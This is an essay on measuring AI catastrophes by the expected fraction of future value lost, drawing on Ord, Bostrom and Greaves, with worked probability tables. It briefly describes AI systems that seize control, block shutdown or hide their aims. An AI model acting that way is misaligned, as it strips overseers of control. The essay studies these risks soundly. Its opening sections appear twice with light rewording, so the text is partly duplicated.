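# Measuring AI catastrophes by the expected fraction of future value lost

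## Why define an AI catastrophe by lost value instead of by extinction?

People who study the long-term dangers of AI often estimate the percentage chance that it will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, but they don't all count the same events as catastrophes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, will destroy humanity's potential this century, according to *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of Ord's book. His figure covers futures in which everyone dies and those in which people live on under a system they can never remove. If another forecaster says 4 percent but counts only the chance that AI kills everyone, nobody can tell from the two numbers who is more worried. The second forecaster may think a permanent AI-backed dictatorship is quite likely, but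 have left it out because it need not kill anybody.

Published estimates of the total risk from all dangers have the same problem. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century fairly typical, but his footnote cites an informal poll that covered only human extinction and had a median answer of 19 percent. In a 2019 talk, Ord put the total risk over the coming century at roughly one in six, which is close to the poll's figure, but he also counted worlds in which civilisation collapses permanently or a tyranny never ends.

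One proposal for comparing catastrophes is to ask how much of the future's expected value each would destroy. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Take a scale on which immediate human extinction is worth 0. If the future has an even chance of being worth 100 or 20, its expected value is 60. An event that cuts the chance of the better future to 5 percent lowers the expected value to 24. That is a loss of 60 percent, even though the event may not have killed anyone.

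Four outcomes recur in discussions of AI. The most obvious is extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than they are, to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

In disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose control over how the world goes. Maheshwari retells Ord's worry about a system that takes control of the internet, improves its own intelligence and blocks every attempt to shut it down. People might still live decently after that, if they were lucky in the system's values. (The term "AI takeover" covers both disempowerment and extinction when AI systems cause them by seizing power against their developers' intentions.)

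Lock-in means that a regime or a set of values becomes so stable that it is very unlikely ever to change. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Life becomes grim, and a resistance forms. People expect to overthrow the dictators within their lifetimes, because only the regime's inner core knows that the technology has made this impossible.

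In AI succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings who shape, and mostly populate, the future. In the bleakest version, described in Bostrom's 2013 paper, machines replace biological intelligence and build a very rich and capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth. The value of that future would look very different if the machines were conscious and happy, even though the number of surviving humans would be the same.

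### From extinction to potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this definition because it draws a natural line that everybody understands, but the line takes some care to draw. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, by the heat death of the universe at the latest, so the definition needs the word "premature". She also warns against focusing on the species. If our descendants evolved into a species biologists no longer classed as *Homo sapiens*, or settled other planets and left the Earth empty, that need not be terrible. She settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

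These repairs do not solve the main problem, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate with an example. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano fills the air with ash, farming fails for decades, and the last people die. The extinction definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, but the regime had already done most of the damage, so there was little left to lose. Without the eruption, some other accident would have caused extinction sooner or later.

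Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, never limited it to extinction. His 2002 definition also covered outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. His 2013 definition, now the most quoted, covers the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorted the possibilities into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets near the limits of feasible technology; "flawed realization", where humanity gets there but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value; and "subsequent ruination", where a good start later goes permanently wrong.

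Bostrom's unconscious machines are a case of flawed realization. He acknowledges that calling a technologically mature civilisation flawed takes a value judgment, whereas extinction and stagnation are matters of fact. So the concept included a view about what is worth having well before anyone wrote "expected value" into the definition.

This definition handles the supervolcano story well, since it places the catastrophe at the rise of the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping after a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth. Denying that this is an existential catastrophe would leave out exactly the kind of event that people working on existential risk hope to prevent, but calling it one would be odd if humanity later escaped, because the loss would not have been permanent. They explain the difficulty by saying that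 the regime has destroyed most of humanity's potential but not all of it, so a definition that treats potential as either intact or destroyed doesn't fit.

Ord nevertheless went back to the word "potential" five years later. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and divides such catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation persists in a terrible form. Ord stipulates that a case still counts if a remote chance of recovery remains, and he leaves the thresholds vague. This gives a sensible verdict on the regime, but the verdict then depends on how remote the chance of recovery is, which is a question about probabilities.

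Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, extends the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Neither therefore treats the end of the human species as a loss in itself. If AIs replaced humans, that could count as destroying humanity's potential or fulfilling it, depending on the successors.

### Why potential leads back to expected value

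Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world. The definition doesn't require permanence, so an event can still count as a catastrophe when there is a small chance of escape.

Suppose the future is worth 100 before the regime arrives and nothing if the regime lasts, and there is a one in ten chance of escape with full recovery. When the regime takes over, expected value drops from 100 to 10. If the last hope of escape later disappears, it drops from 10 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this single history contains two existential catastrophes. The second loss is only a ninth as large as the first, but it qualifies because it destroys all the expected value that remained.

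Greaves considers a stricter definition of "potential", as the value of the best future that is still possible, and finds two faults with it. The first is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly as it was, so potential would never fall under this definition. Counting only realistic possibilities would make the definition depend on probabilities again, because a possibility is realistic when its probability is high enough.

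In her other objection, which does not rely on exotic physics, she imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 percent chance that somebody overthrows it. Because it could still be overthrown, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. Potential in this sense has not dropped, so the definition does not count the takeover as a catastrophe. I find it hard to see how anyone could accept that verdict and still want to use the concept for practical purposes.

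## Why define an AI catastrophe by lost value instead of by extinction?

People who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, but they don't all count the same events as catastrophes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, will destroy humanity's potential this century, an estimate mentioned in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of his book. Ord's estimate includes futures in which everyone dies and futures in which people live on under a system they can never remove. If another forecaster says 4 percent and means only the chance that AI kills everyone, nobody can tell from the two numbers who is more worried. The second forecaster may think a permanent AI-backed dictatorship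 quite likely, but have left it out because it need not kill anybody.

Published estimates of total risk have the same problem. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century fairly typical, but his footnote cites an informal poll about human extinction alone, with a median answer of 19 percent. In a 2019 talk, Ord put the total risk over the coming century at roughly one in six, which is close to the poll's median, but his estimate also included worlds where civilisation collapses permanently or a tyranny never ends.

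One proposal for making such numbers comparable is to estimate how much of the future's value each outcome would destroy. It uses expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose immediate human extinction is worth 0, and the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. Its expected value is then 60. An event that cuts the chance of the better future to 5 percent, even if it kills no one, lowers the expected value to 24, a loss of 60 percent.

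Four outcomes come up often in discussions of AI. The simplest is extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined someone asking a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

In disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose control over how the world goes. Maheshwari retells Ord's worry about a system that takes control of the internet, improves its own intelligence and blocks every attempt to shut it down. People might still live decently after that, if they were lucky in the system's values. (The term "AI takeover" covers both disempowerment and extinction when AI systems cause them by seizing power against their developers' intentions.)

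Lock-in occurs when a regime or set of values becomes so stable that it is very unlikely ever to change. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Life turns grim, a resistance forms, and people hope to overthrow the dictators within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that the technology has made this impossible.

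In AI succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings who shape, and mostly populate, the future. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a bleak version in which machines take over from biological intelligence and build a very rich and capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth. If the machines were conscious and happy, the outcome would look much better, even though the same number of humans would survive.

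### From extinction to potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this definition because it draws a natural line that is easy to understand. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, so the definition needs the word "premature". She also warns against focusing on the species. Our descendants could evolve into something that biologists no longer classed as *Homo sapiens*, or settle other planets and leave the Earth empty, without anything terrible happening. Her version of the definition is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

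These repairs do not solve the main problem, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate with a story. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. There is no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano fills the air with ash, farming fails for decades, and the last people die. The extinction definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, but most of the value was lost when the regime took control. Without the eruption, some other accident would eventually have caused extinction.

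Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, never limited it to extinction. His 2002 definition included outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. His best-known definition, from 2013, covers the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided the possibilities into four classes, the first of which is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets near the limits of feasible technology. In a "flawed realization", humanity gets there, but in a way that irreparably wastes most of the possible value. In "subsequent ruination", things start well but later go permanently wrong.

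Bostrom's unconscious machines are a case of flawed realization. He acknowledges that calling a technologically mature civilisation flawed takes a value judgment, whereas extinction and stagnation are matters of fact. So the concept already included a view about what is worth having before Cotton-Barratt and Ord added "expected value" to the definition.

Bostrom's definition handles the supervolcano story well because it places the catastrophe at the rise of the regime, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord change one detail. In their new version, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Saying that no existential catastrophe has happened would leave out exactly the kind of event that people working on existential risk hope to prevent. But calling it an existential catastrophe is odd if humanity later escapes, because then the loss was never permanent.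 They attribute the problem to treating potential as either intact or destroyed, when the regime has taken most of it and left some.

Ord nevertheless returned to the word "potential" five years later. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that the research group Convergence Analysis sets beside Bostrom's in a post. The book divides such catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation persists in a terrible form. Ord counts a case even if a remote chance of recovery remains, and he leaves the thresholds vague. This gives a sensible verdict on the regime with a slight chance of escape, but the verdict then depends on how probable escape is.

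Bostrom and Ord both define "humanity" broadly enough that the end of the human species is not always a loss. Bostrom uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. If AIs replaced humans, that could count as destroying humanity's potential or fulfilling it, depending on the successors.

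### Why potential leads back to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...", where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. The loss does not have to be permanent, so an event can count even if it leaves a small chance of escape.

Suppose the future is worth 100 before the regime takes over and nothing under it, with a one in ten chance of escape and full recovery. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 10. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value drops from 10 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that such a history contains two existential catastrophes. The second loss is only a ninth as large as the first, but it qualifies because it is measured against the expected value that remained, and it takes all of it.

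Greaves tries defining "potential" more strictly, as the value of the best future that is still possible, but finds that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly, so potential would never fall under this definition. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring probability back into the definition, because a possibility is realistic only if it is probable enough.

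Her other objection, which does not rely on exotic physics, imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so potential in this sense has hardly dropped and the dictatorship does not count as a catastrophe. A concept of catastrophe that excludes this case has little practical use.

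Greaves also considers a reading of "potential" that Ord raises in a note to his book: the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This reading excludes cases that should count. People fear a locked-in dictatorship because humanity would not be following the best course, so assuming that it does removes the dictatorship from the calculation. The remaining option is to define potential as the probability-weighted value of the possible futures, which is the same as expected value. Greaves does not claim that her argument for this is watertight.

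Other attempts to avoid expected value have similar problems. Maheshwari interprets Ord's "potential" as the set of all futures still open to humanity, and notes that this set includes genocides and long ages of suffering. Extinction would then be bad partly because it prevents them. Counting only the good futures fixes this, but requires judging which futures are good. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter mentions Daniel Dewey's suggestion to count the remaining options, but objects that this could reduce to a physics question about how many particles there are and how many ways they can be arranged.

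The same commenter thinks that people rarely need the expected-value definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord partly agree. They say that all the definitions often give the same answer, and they advise using "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, because "existential risk" is jargon. AI forecasters can follow this advice if they have the solar-system calculator in mind, but not if they fear the secret dictatorship, which "extinction risk" doesn't cover.

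### Gains as well as losses

A definition in terms of expected value can also cover events that greatly increase it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Escape from the totalitarian regime would be one, and the origin of life was probably another. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Bostrom's definition has no separate category for eucatastrophes. He compares the world with the best it could become, so missing a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this unnatural. If life never arose on a planet where it might have, few people would call the billions of empty years a disaster.

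Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among possible future eucatastrophes, and uses a simple model to show how closely catastrophe and eucatastrophe can be linked. If the future is worth 100 when advanced AI goes well and 10 when it doesn't, and the odds are even, its expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45, so success is a eucatastrophe, failure is a catastrophe, and anyone who improves the odds both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope. If the odds of success are instead 95 percent, the expected value is 95.5, so success adds only 4.5 while failure subtracts 85.5. Failure is still a catastrophe, but success is now only slightly better than expected.

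### A threshold or a scale

One use of expected lost value is to set a threshold that separates existential catastrophes from other events. Greaves suggests counting a loss of 90 percent as "a large fraction" but would also find 50 percent reasonable. Convergence Analysis would reserve "existential catastrophe" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and classifies smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes". Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok" also depends on such a threshold, because the rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

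The other job is to supply a continuous scale that scores every outcome by the fraction of value it would destroy. Using this scale instead of a threshold can change a decision. Suppose one project lowers the chance of immediate extinction by 2 percentage points, and another lowers by 5 points the chance of a lock-in that would destroy 45 percent of the future's value. With the threshold at 50 percent, the lock-in project prevents no existential catastrophes and looks worthless. On the scale, it preserves an expected 2.25 percent of the future's value, slightly more than the 2 percent that the extinction project preserves. The forum essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues more generally that the vocabulary of existential risk has entrenched old rules of thumb and draws people away from expected-value analysis.

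A threshold also leads to disputes about which events count as catastrophes. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it is brief, unlike the cases people worry about. Her preferred definition requires a permanent loss and so excludes this one, which is a reasonable way to keep the category consistent. A scale of lost value avoids the question, because it scores the episode as badly as extinction if the loss is as large.

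People who use this scale have to make more judgments, though. To compare Ord's 1 in 10 with the imagined 4 percent, both forecasters would have to split their totals by outcome and estimate the fraction of future value lost in each. They would have to decide whether a world in which humans survive without power has lost a fifth of its value or nearly all of it, and whether a world of conscious machines has lost any.

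## How is the fraction of future value lost calculated?

To calculate the fraction of the future's value that an event would destroy, a forecaster needs the expected value of the future as things stand, its expected value if the event happens, and its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves uses V for value, E[V] for expected value, C for the event and X for the extinction. In her definition,

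fraction lost by C = (E[V] − E[V given C]) ÷ (E[V] − E[V given X])

The first bracket is the drop in expected value that C causes. The second is what she calls the value of the future of humanity, meaning all the value that immediate extinction would destroy. C is an existential catastrophe if the fraction exceeds a threshold α, which she sets at 90 or 50 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks the future could go in four ways. The probabilities and values in this table are invented.

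| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| AI takeover with survivors | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 86.6% |
| Lock-in | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 59.7% |
| Ordinary future | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | −34.2% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.745, which is the expected value of the future. Extinction would eliminate all of it. Takeover with survivors would leave 0.1, a loss of 0.645, or 86.6 percent of 0.745. Lock-in and takeover would both pass a threshold of 50 percent but not one of 90 percent.

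The ordinary future has a negative score because it is better than the current expectation, which already includes a 30 percent chance that something goes badly wrong. Multiplying each fraction by its probability and adding the results gives zero, because gains and losses around an average cancel. An outcome worse than extinction would score more than 100 percent.

The value given to an outcome can itself be an average. The 0.1 for takeover, for example, might combine a 90 percent chance that the AI systems leave people with a future worth 0 and a 10 percent chance that they are kind enough to make it worth 1.

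Extinction counts as a 100 percent loss only if nothing valuable comes after humans. In comments on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo argues that another intelligent, sentient species might well evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. On those assumptions, the chance that no such species appears is about 0.05 percent. He also expects the new species to be roughly as good as humans, so he thinks an asteroid that killed everyone would destroy very little expected value. The 132 million years is a guess based on the timing of mass extinctions, so the 0.05 percent figure is not very reliable. Grilo makes an exception for extinction caused by hostile AI, because the AI would still be there to stop another species from taking control.

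### Why the scale needs no zero point or unit

The formula uses only ratios of differences in value, so it works even though nobody knows what units to measure the value of the future in, or which future should count as having zero value.

Temperature shows why this helps. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, explains that an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. Ratios of temperatures, however, change between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The number 20 is twice 10, but 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales, so a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 in Fahrenheit too. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, similarly say that ratios of utility would need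 some option with a privileged zero.

Multiplying every value in the worked example by 200 and then subtracting 50 shows this. Extinction becomes −50, takeover −30, lock-in 10 and the ordinary future 150, and the expected value is 99. Takeover lowers the expected value by 129 and extinction lowers it by 149, and 129 divided by 149 is still 86.6 percent. Dividing takeover's drop by the expected value alone would have given a meaningless 130 percent. For the same reason, Greaves can ignore value that has nothing to do with humanity. The happiness of aliens in a distant galaxy, for example, would add the same amount to all three expected values and cancel out. The formula assumes that the future is better in expectation than extinction, which some moral views deny.

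### Value as it turns out, or expected value?

Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value that is actually lost. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent. On this definition, people living under it couldn't be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might turn out to be short-lived. Before the takeover, people could still say that it would probably be an existential catastrophe, and try to prevent it.

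The definition also covers some odd cases. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across the road slightly changes which people are born later, and that a century on this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. The act of helping would then count as an existential catastrophe. She finds this result a little strange but not obviously harmful, because nobody could have foreseen the takeover and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly.

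One way to exclude the road-crossing would be to count only harm that is part of the event itself. That roughly fits the Boxing Day Tsunami, which we call a catastrophe partly because of the deaths that were part of it. But it would exclude extinction and lock-in too, because nearly all of their cost lies in the future that follows. Another way is to require the harm to be reasonably predictable. By then probabilities have already come into the definition, and Greaves thinks it more natural to use expected value from the start. A forecaster has little choice, because the actual value of the future isn't available in advance. (Greaves adds that people who reject expected value as a guide to decisions can substitute their own measure of how good an uncertain future is.)

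### Whose probabilities?

Greaves prefers to use evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility, whether or not anyone has worked this out correctly. They vary between people who have different evidence, and they change as new evidence comes in. She prefers them to the forecaster's actual beliefs because beliefs can change for bad reasons. A bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make somebody much more pessimistic about humanity's future, but nobody would call the tingle a catastrophe.

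Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind when they proposed the expected-value definition. Greaves thinks this can work, but not if the probabilities come from fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, so no event can lower the future's expected value. The probabilities would have to come from a coarser description of the world, like the one that gives a fair coin a one-half chance of heads even in a deterministic universe. President Kennedy seems to have meant something like this when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

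Objective chances have the advantage of not depending on what anybody knows. The chance that a dictatorship will last forever can be close to 1 even if all its subjects expect it to fall. But biology, psychology and the social sciences all describe the world more coarsely than physics, and it isn't clear which description should supply the chances. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities to avoid this complication, though she thinks someone could reasonably choose objective chances. Evidential probabilities are the practical choice for AI forecasts because forecasters have no way to determine the objective chance of a takeover.

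### Discovering a catastrophe is not causing one

Evidential probabilities make it unclear what "given C" should mean in the formula. The expected value given C can't be the one people would calculate after C has happened, because after extinction nobody is left to calculate it, and after a secret lock-in people may still believe that recovery is near.

The standard alternative is conditioning, in which the forecaster keeps only the possible worlds where C happens and scales up their probabilities until they add up to 1. Greaves tests this method on Secret Lock-in, her name for the dictatorship described earlier that only its inner core knows to be permanent. Suppose the public finds out that it is permanent. Conditioning conflicts with the intuition that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over and that the discovery is just bad news about it.

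In an invented example, the public thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the regime is locked in, which would make the future worth 0, and a 90 percent chance that people will overthrow it and have a future worth 1. The expected value is therefore 0.9. These odds can be represented as 1,000 equally likely worlds, 100 of which have a locked-in regime. Convincing evidence of lock-in comes out in 90 of those 100 worlds. In the other 900, the regime can still fall, but equally convincing evidence comes out in 10 of them anyway, perhaps because the dictators forged it to discourage the resistance. The evidence therefore comes out in 100 worlds, 90 of which have a locked-in regime. Once the public sees the evidence, the expected value drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a loss of 89 percent, so with a threshold of 50 percent the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

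Greaves's remedy is counterfactual imaging, a way to calculate what would happen if the evidence came out. It moves the probability of each world without the evidence to the worlds that would have resulted if the evidence had appeared there, instead of throwing that probability away, and it leaves the past unchanged. Evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause a lock-in, so the 10 locked-in worlds without evidence become locked-in worlds with evidence, and the 890 worlds without evidence where the regime can fall become worlds with misleading evidence. The chance of lock-in stays at 10 percent and expected value stays at 0.9, so the discovery causes no loss of expected value.

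This can sound wrong, because the regime probably would be locked in if convincing evidence came out. Greaves replies that this objection reasons backwards from the evidence to its likely cause, which imaging is designed not to do. Imaging does count the evidence's effects, so if the news made the resistance give up, the loss from that would be included. It also gives the right result for the takeover, provided the event is described as a takeover by a locked-in regime. Imaging on that event makes lock-in certain, even if nobody in the story ever learns of it.

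The technique comes from causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects rather than by what they are evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the usual test case, Newcomb's problem. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there, so taking one box has the higher expected value when calculated by conditioning, while taking both has the higher expected value when calculated by imaging.

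Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and someone who would take one box may not share Greaves's preference for imaging. She doesn't insist on imaging. She says that counting the discovery as a catastrophe wouldn't lead people to waste effort trying to prevent it, because they couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

Forecasters who draw causal diagrams may already be using imaging. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in causal models without loops, the probabilities that follow an intervention are imaging probabilities. To calculate them, a forecaster sets the event to "happens", leaves its causes unchanged and recalculates whatever depends on it.

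The choice between conditioning and imaging makes no difference in the worked example if each outcome has a single fixed value, because every world with that outcome is then worth the same. The choice matters more for warning signs, such as researchers finding that a widely used AI system had been hiding its aims. Conditioning on that finding might give a large loss of expected value, because the finding suggests that the world is in more danger than people thought. Imaging would count only the effects of the finding, which could easily amount to a gain if people shut the system down as a result.

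Conditioning and imaging both understate the loss from catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent lock-in happened in 2010 and people have known about it since, their 2023 probabilities already account for it, so the formula gives a loss of zero. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the event, which seems to solve the problem. The problem doesn't arise in forecasts of future AI catastrophes.

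### Getting the values from gambles

The formula takes the forecaster's values of 0.1 for takeover and 0.3 for lock-in as given. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in an essay collected in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), describe a method for finding such values. A person compares getting an outcome for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. The person adjusts p until the two options seem equally good. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, the gamble has an expected value of p, so the outcome is also worth p.

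The same method can measure retained value, or one minus the fraction lost, if the top prize is the baseline, here the future as currently expected. The forecaster in the worked example should be indifferent between a guaranteed takeover with survivors and a gamble with a 13.4 percent chance that the world keeps its present prospects and an 86.6 percent chance of immediate extinction. For lock-in, the chance of keeping present prospects would have to be 40.3 percent.

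The ordinary future is better than the baseline of present prospects, so no chance of the baseline could match it. The forecaster must instead compare getting the baseline for certain with a chance of the ordinary future, and should be indifferent when that chance is 74.5 percent.

These numbers depend on four assumptions about the person's preferences, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the person either thinks one is better or thinks they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a very substantive assumption. Someone comparing a poor but free human world with a rich world of conscious machines may have no view about which is better. They may then be unable to choose across a wide range of probabilities, instead of having a single point of indifference. Transitivity means that if takeover is worse than lock-in and lock-in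 is worse than the ordinary future, then takeover is worse than the ordinary future.

Continuity means that when an outcome is better than one outcome and worse than another, some gamble between those two is equally good. People who would accept no risk of extinction, however small, to escape a decent but powerless life violate this axiom, so the method can't produce a number for them. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Without independence, an answer from one gamble might not apply to others, and the forecaster couldn't justify multiplying values by probabilities.

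Independence is the axiom people are best known for breaking. In the Allais paradox, many people favor certainty in a way the axiom rules out. The method always compares a certain outcome with a gamble, so a person who likes certainty will demand a high p, which makes the certain outcome look better than it would to someone else with the same view of the futures involved. According to the online essay *the entangled dimensions of decision theory*, rejecting independence doesn't by itself make a person inconsistent. But when someone does reject it, the resulting number mixes the value of the outcome with their attitude to risk.

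Even people who accept all four axioms may answer badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is very hard to reason clearly about the value of the future, because neither experience nor theory does much to correct our biases. They suspect that people overrate futures that seem just within reach, much as someone might expect their next promotion to make them permanently happy. People may also be insensitive to scale. A flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system, but the two may feel about equally good. A gamble on human extinction also puts at risk the lives of the person answering and their children, and concern for those lives can easily crowd out thoughts of the long-term future.

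In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many futures that seem wonderful may be worth less than half as much as the best feasible one. If so, a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction would be better than getting one of those seemingly wonderful futures for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Most people would probably refuse the gamble, and it would be hard to tell whether they had a different view of value or hadn't understood the numbers.

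Errors like these can change the results considerably. If the forecaster raised the value of takeover from 0.1 to 0.3, the fraction lost in a takeover would fall from 86.6 to 61.3 percent. The expected value of the future would also rise to 0.775, so the fraction lost in a lock-in would rise slightly, from 59.7 to 61.3 percent, even though the forecaster hadn't changed the value of lock-in.

A forecaster can at least check whether the answers are consistent. With the original numbers, takeover is worth a third as much as lock-in, so a guaranteed takeover should seem as good as a gamble with a one in three chance of lock-in and a two in three chance of extinction. A forecaster who would accept the gamble only if the chance of lock-in were at least 60 percent needs to revise one or more of the answers.

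## Lost compared with what?

The forecaster in the worked example measured every loss against the future as currently expected, which was worth 0.745. The same forecaster could have measured losses against a future in which no catastrophe happens, or against the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 10, ten times as much as the ordinary one. The table shows what each outcome loses against each of the three baselines, with the forecaster's beliefs the same in every column.

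| Outcome | Probability | Loss from present expectation (0.745) | Loss from future without catastrophe (1) | Loss from best feasible future (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI takeover with survivors | 15% | 86.6% | 90% | 99% |
| Lock-in | 10% | 59.7% | 70% | 97% |
| Ordinary future | 70% | −34.2% | 0% | 90% |
| Probability-weighted total | | 0% | 25.5% | 92.55% |

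The gains and losses in the first column cancel, as they did before, and would do so with any other numbers. If the outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, and the forecaster finds the value of each by conditioning, the law of total expectation says that the average of those values, weighted by probability, is E[V]. So

Σ P(outcome) × (E[V] − E[V given outcome]) = E[V] − E[V] = 0

Dividing these drops by the value of the future turns them into fractions, but the total is still zero. Someone who expects paradise and someone who expects ruin would both report an expected loss of zero, so this baseline can be used to score single events but not to measure total AI risk.

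Measured against a future without catastrophe, extinction contributes 5 percentage points to the expected loss, takeover 13.5 and lock-in 7. To use this baseline, the forecaster has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. If the forecaster treated lock-in as an ordinary outcome, the future without catastrophe would be worth 0.9125 instead of 1, and the expected loss would fall from 25.5 to 18.4 percent.

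Of the 92.55 percent loss in the last column, 90 points would remain even without a catastrophe, because the future would then be worth 1 out of a possible 10. Catastrophes add the other 2.55 points.

### Thresholds make it worse

Greaves's threshold α applies to losses measured from the present expectation. With α at 50 percent, extinction, takeover and lock-in all qualify, so the forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe is 30 percent. With α at 60 percent, lock-in falls just short of the threshold and the probability is 20 percent. With α at 90 percent, only extinction qualifies and the probability is 5 percent.

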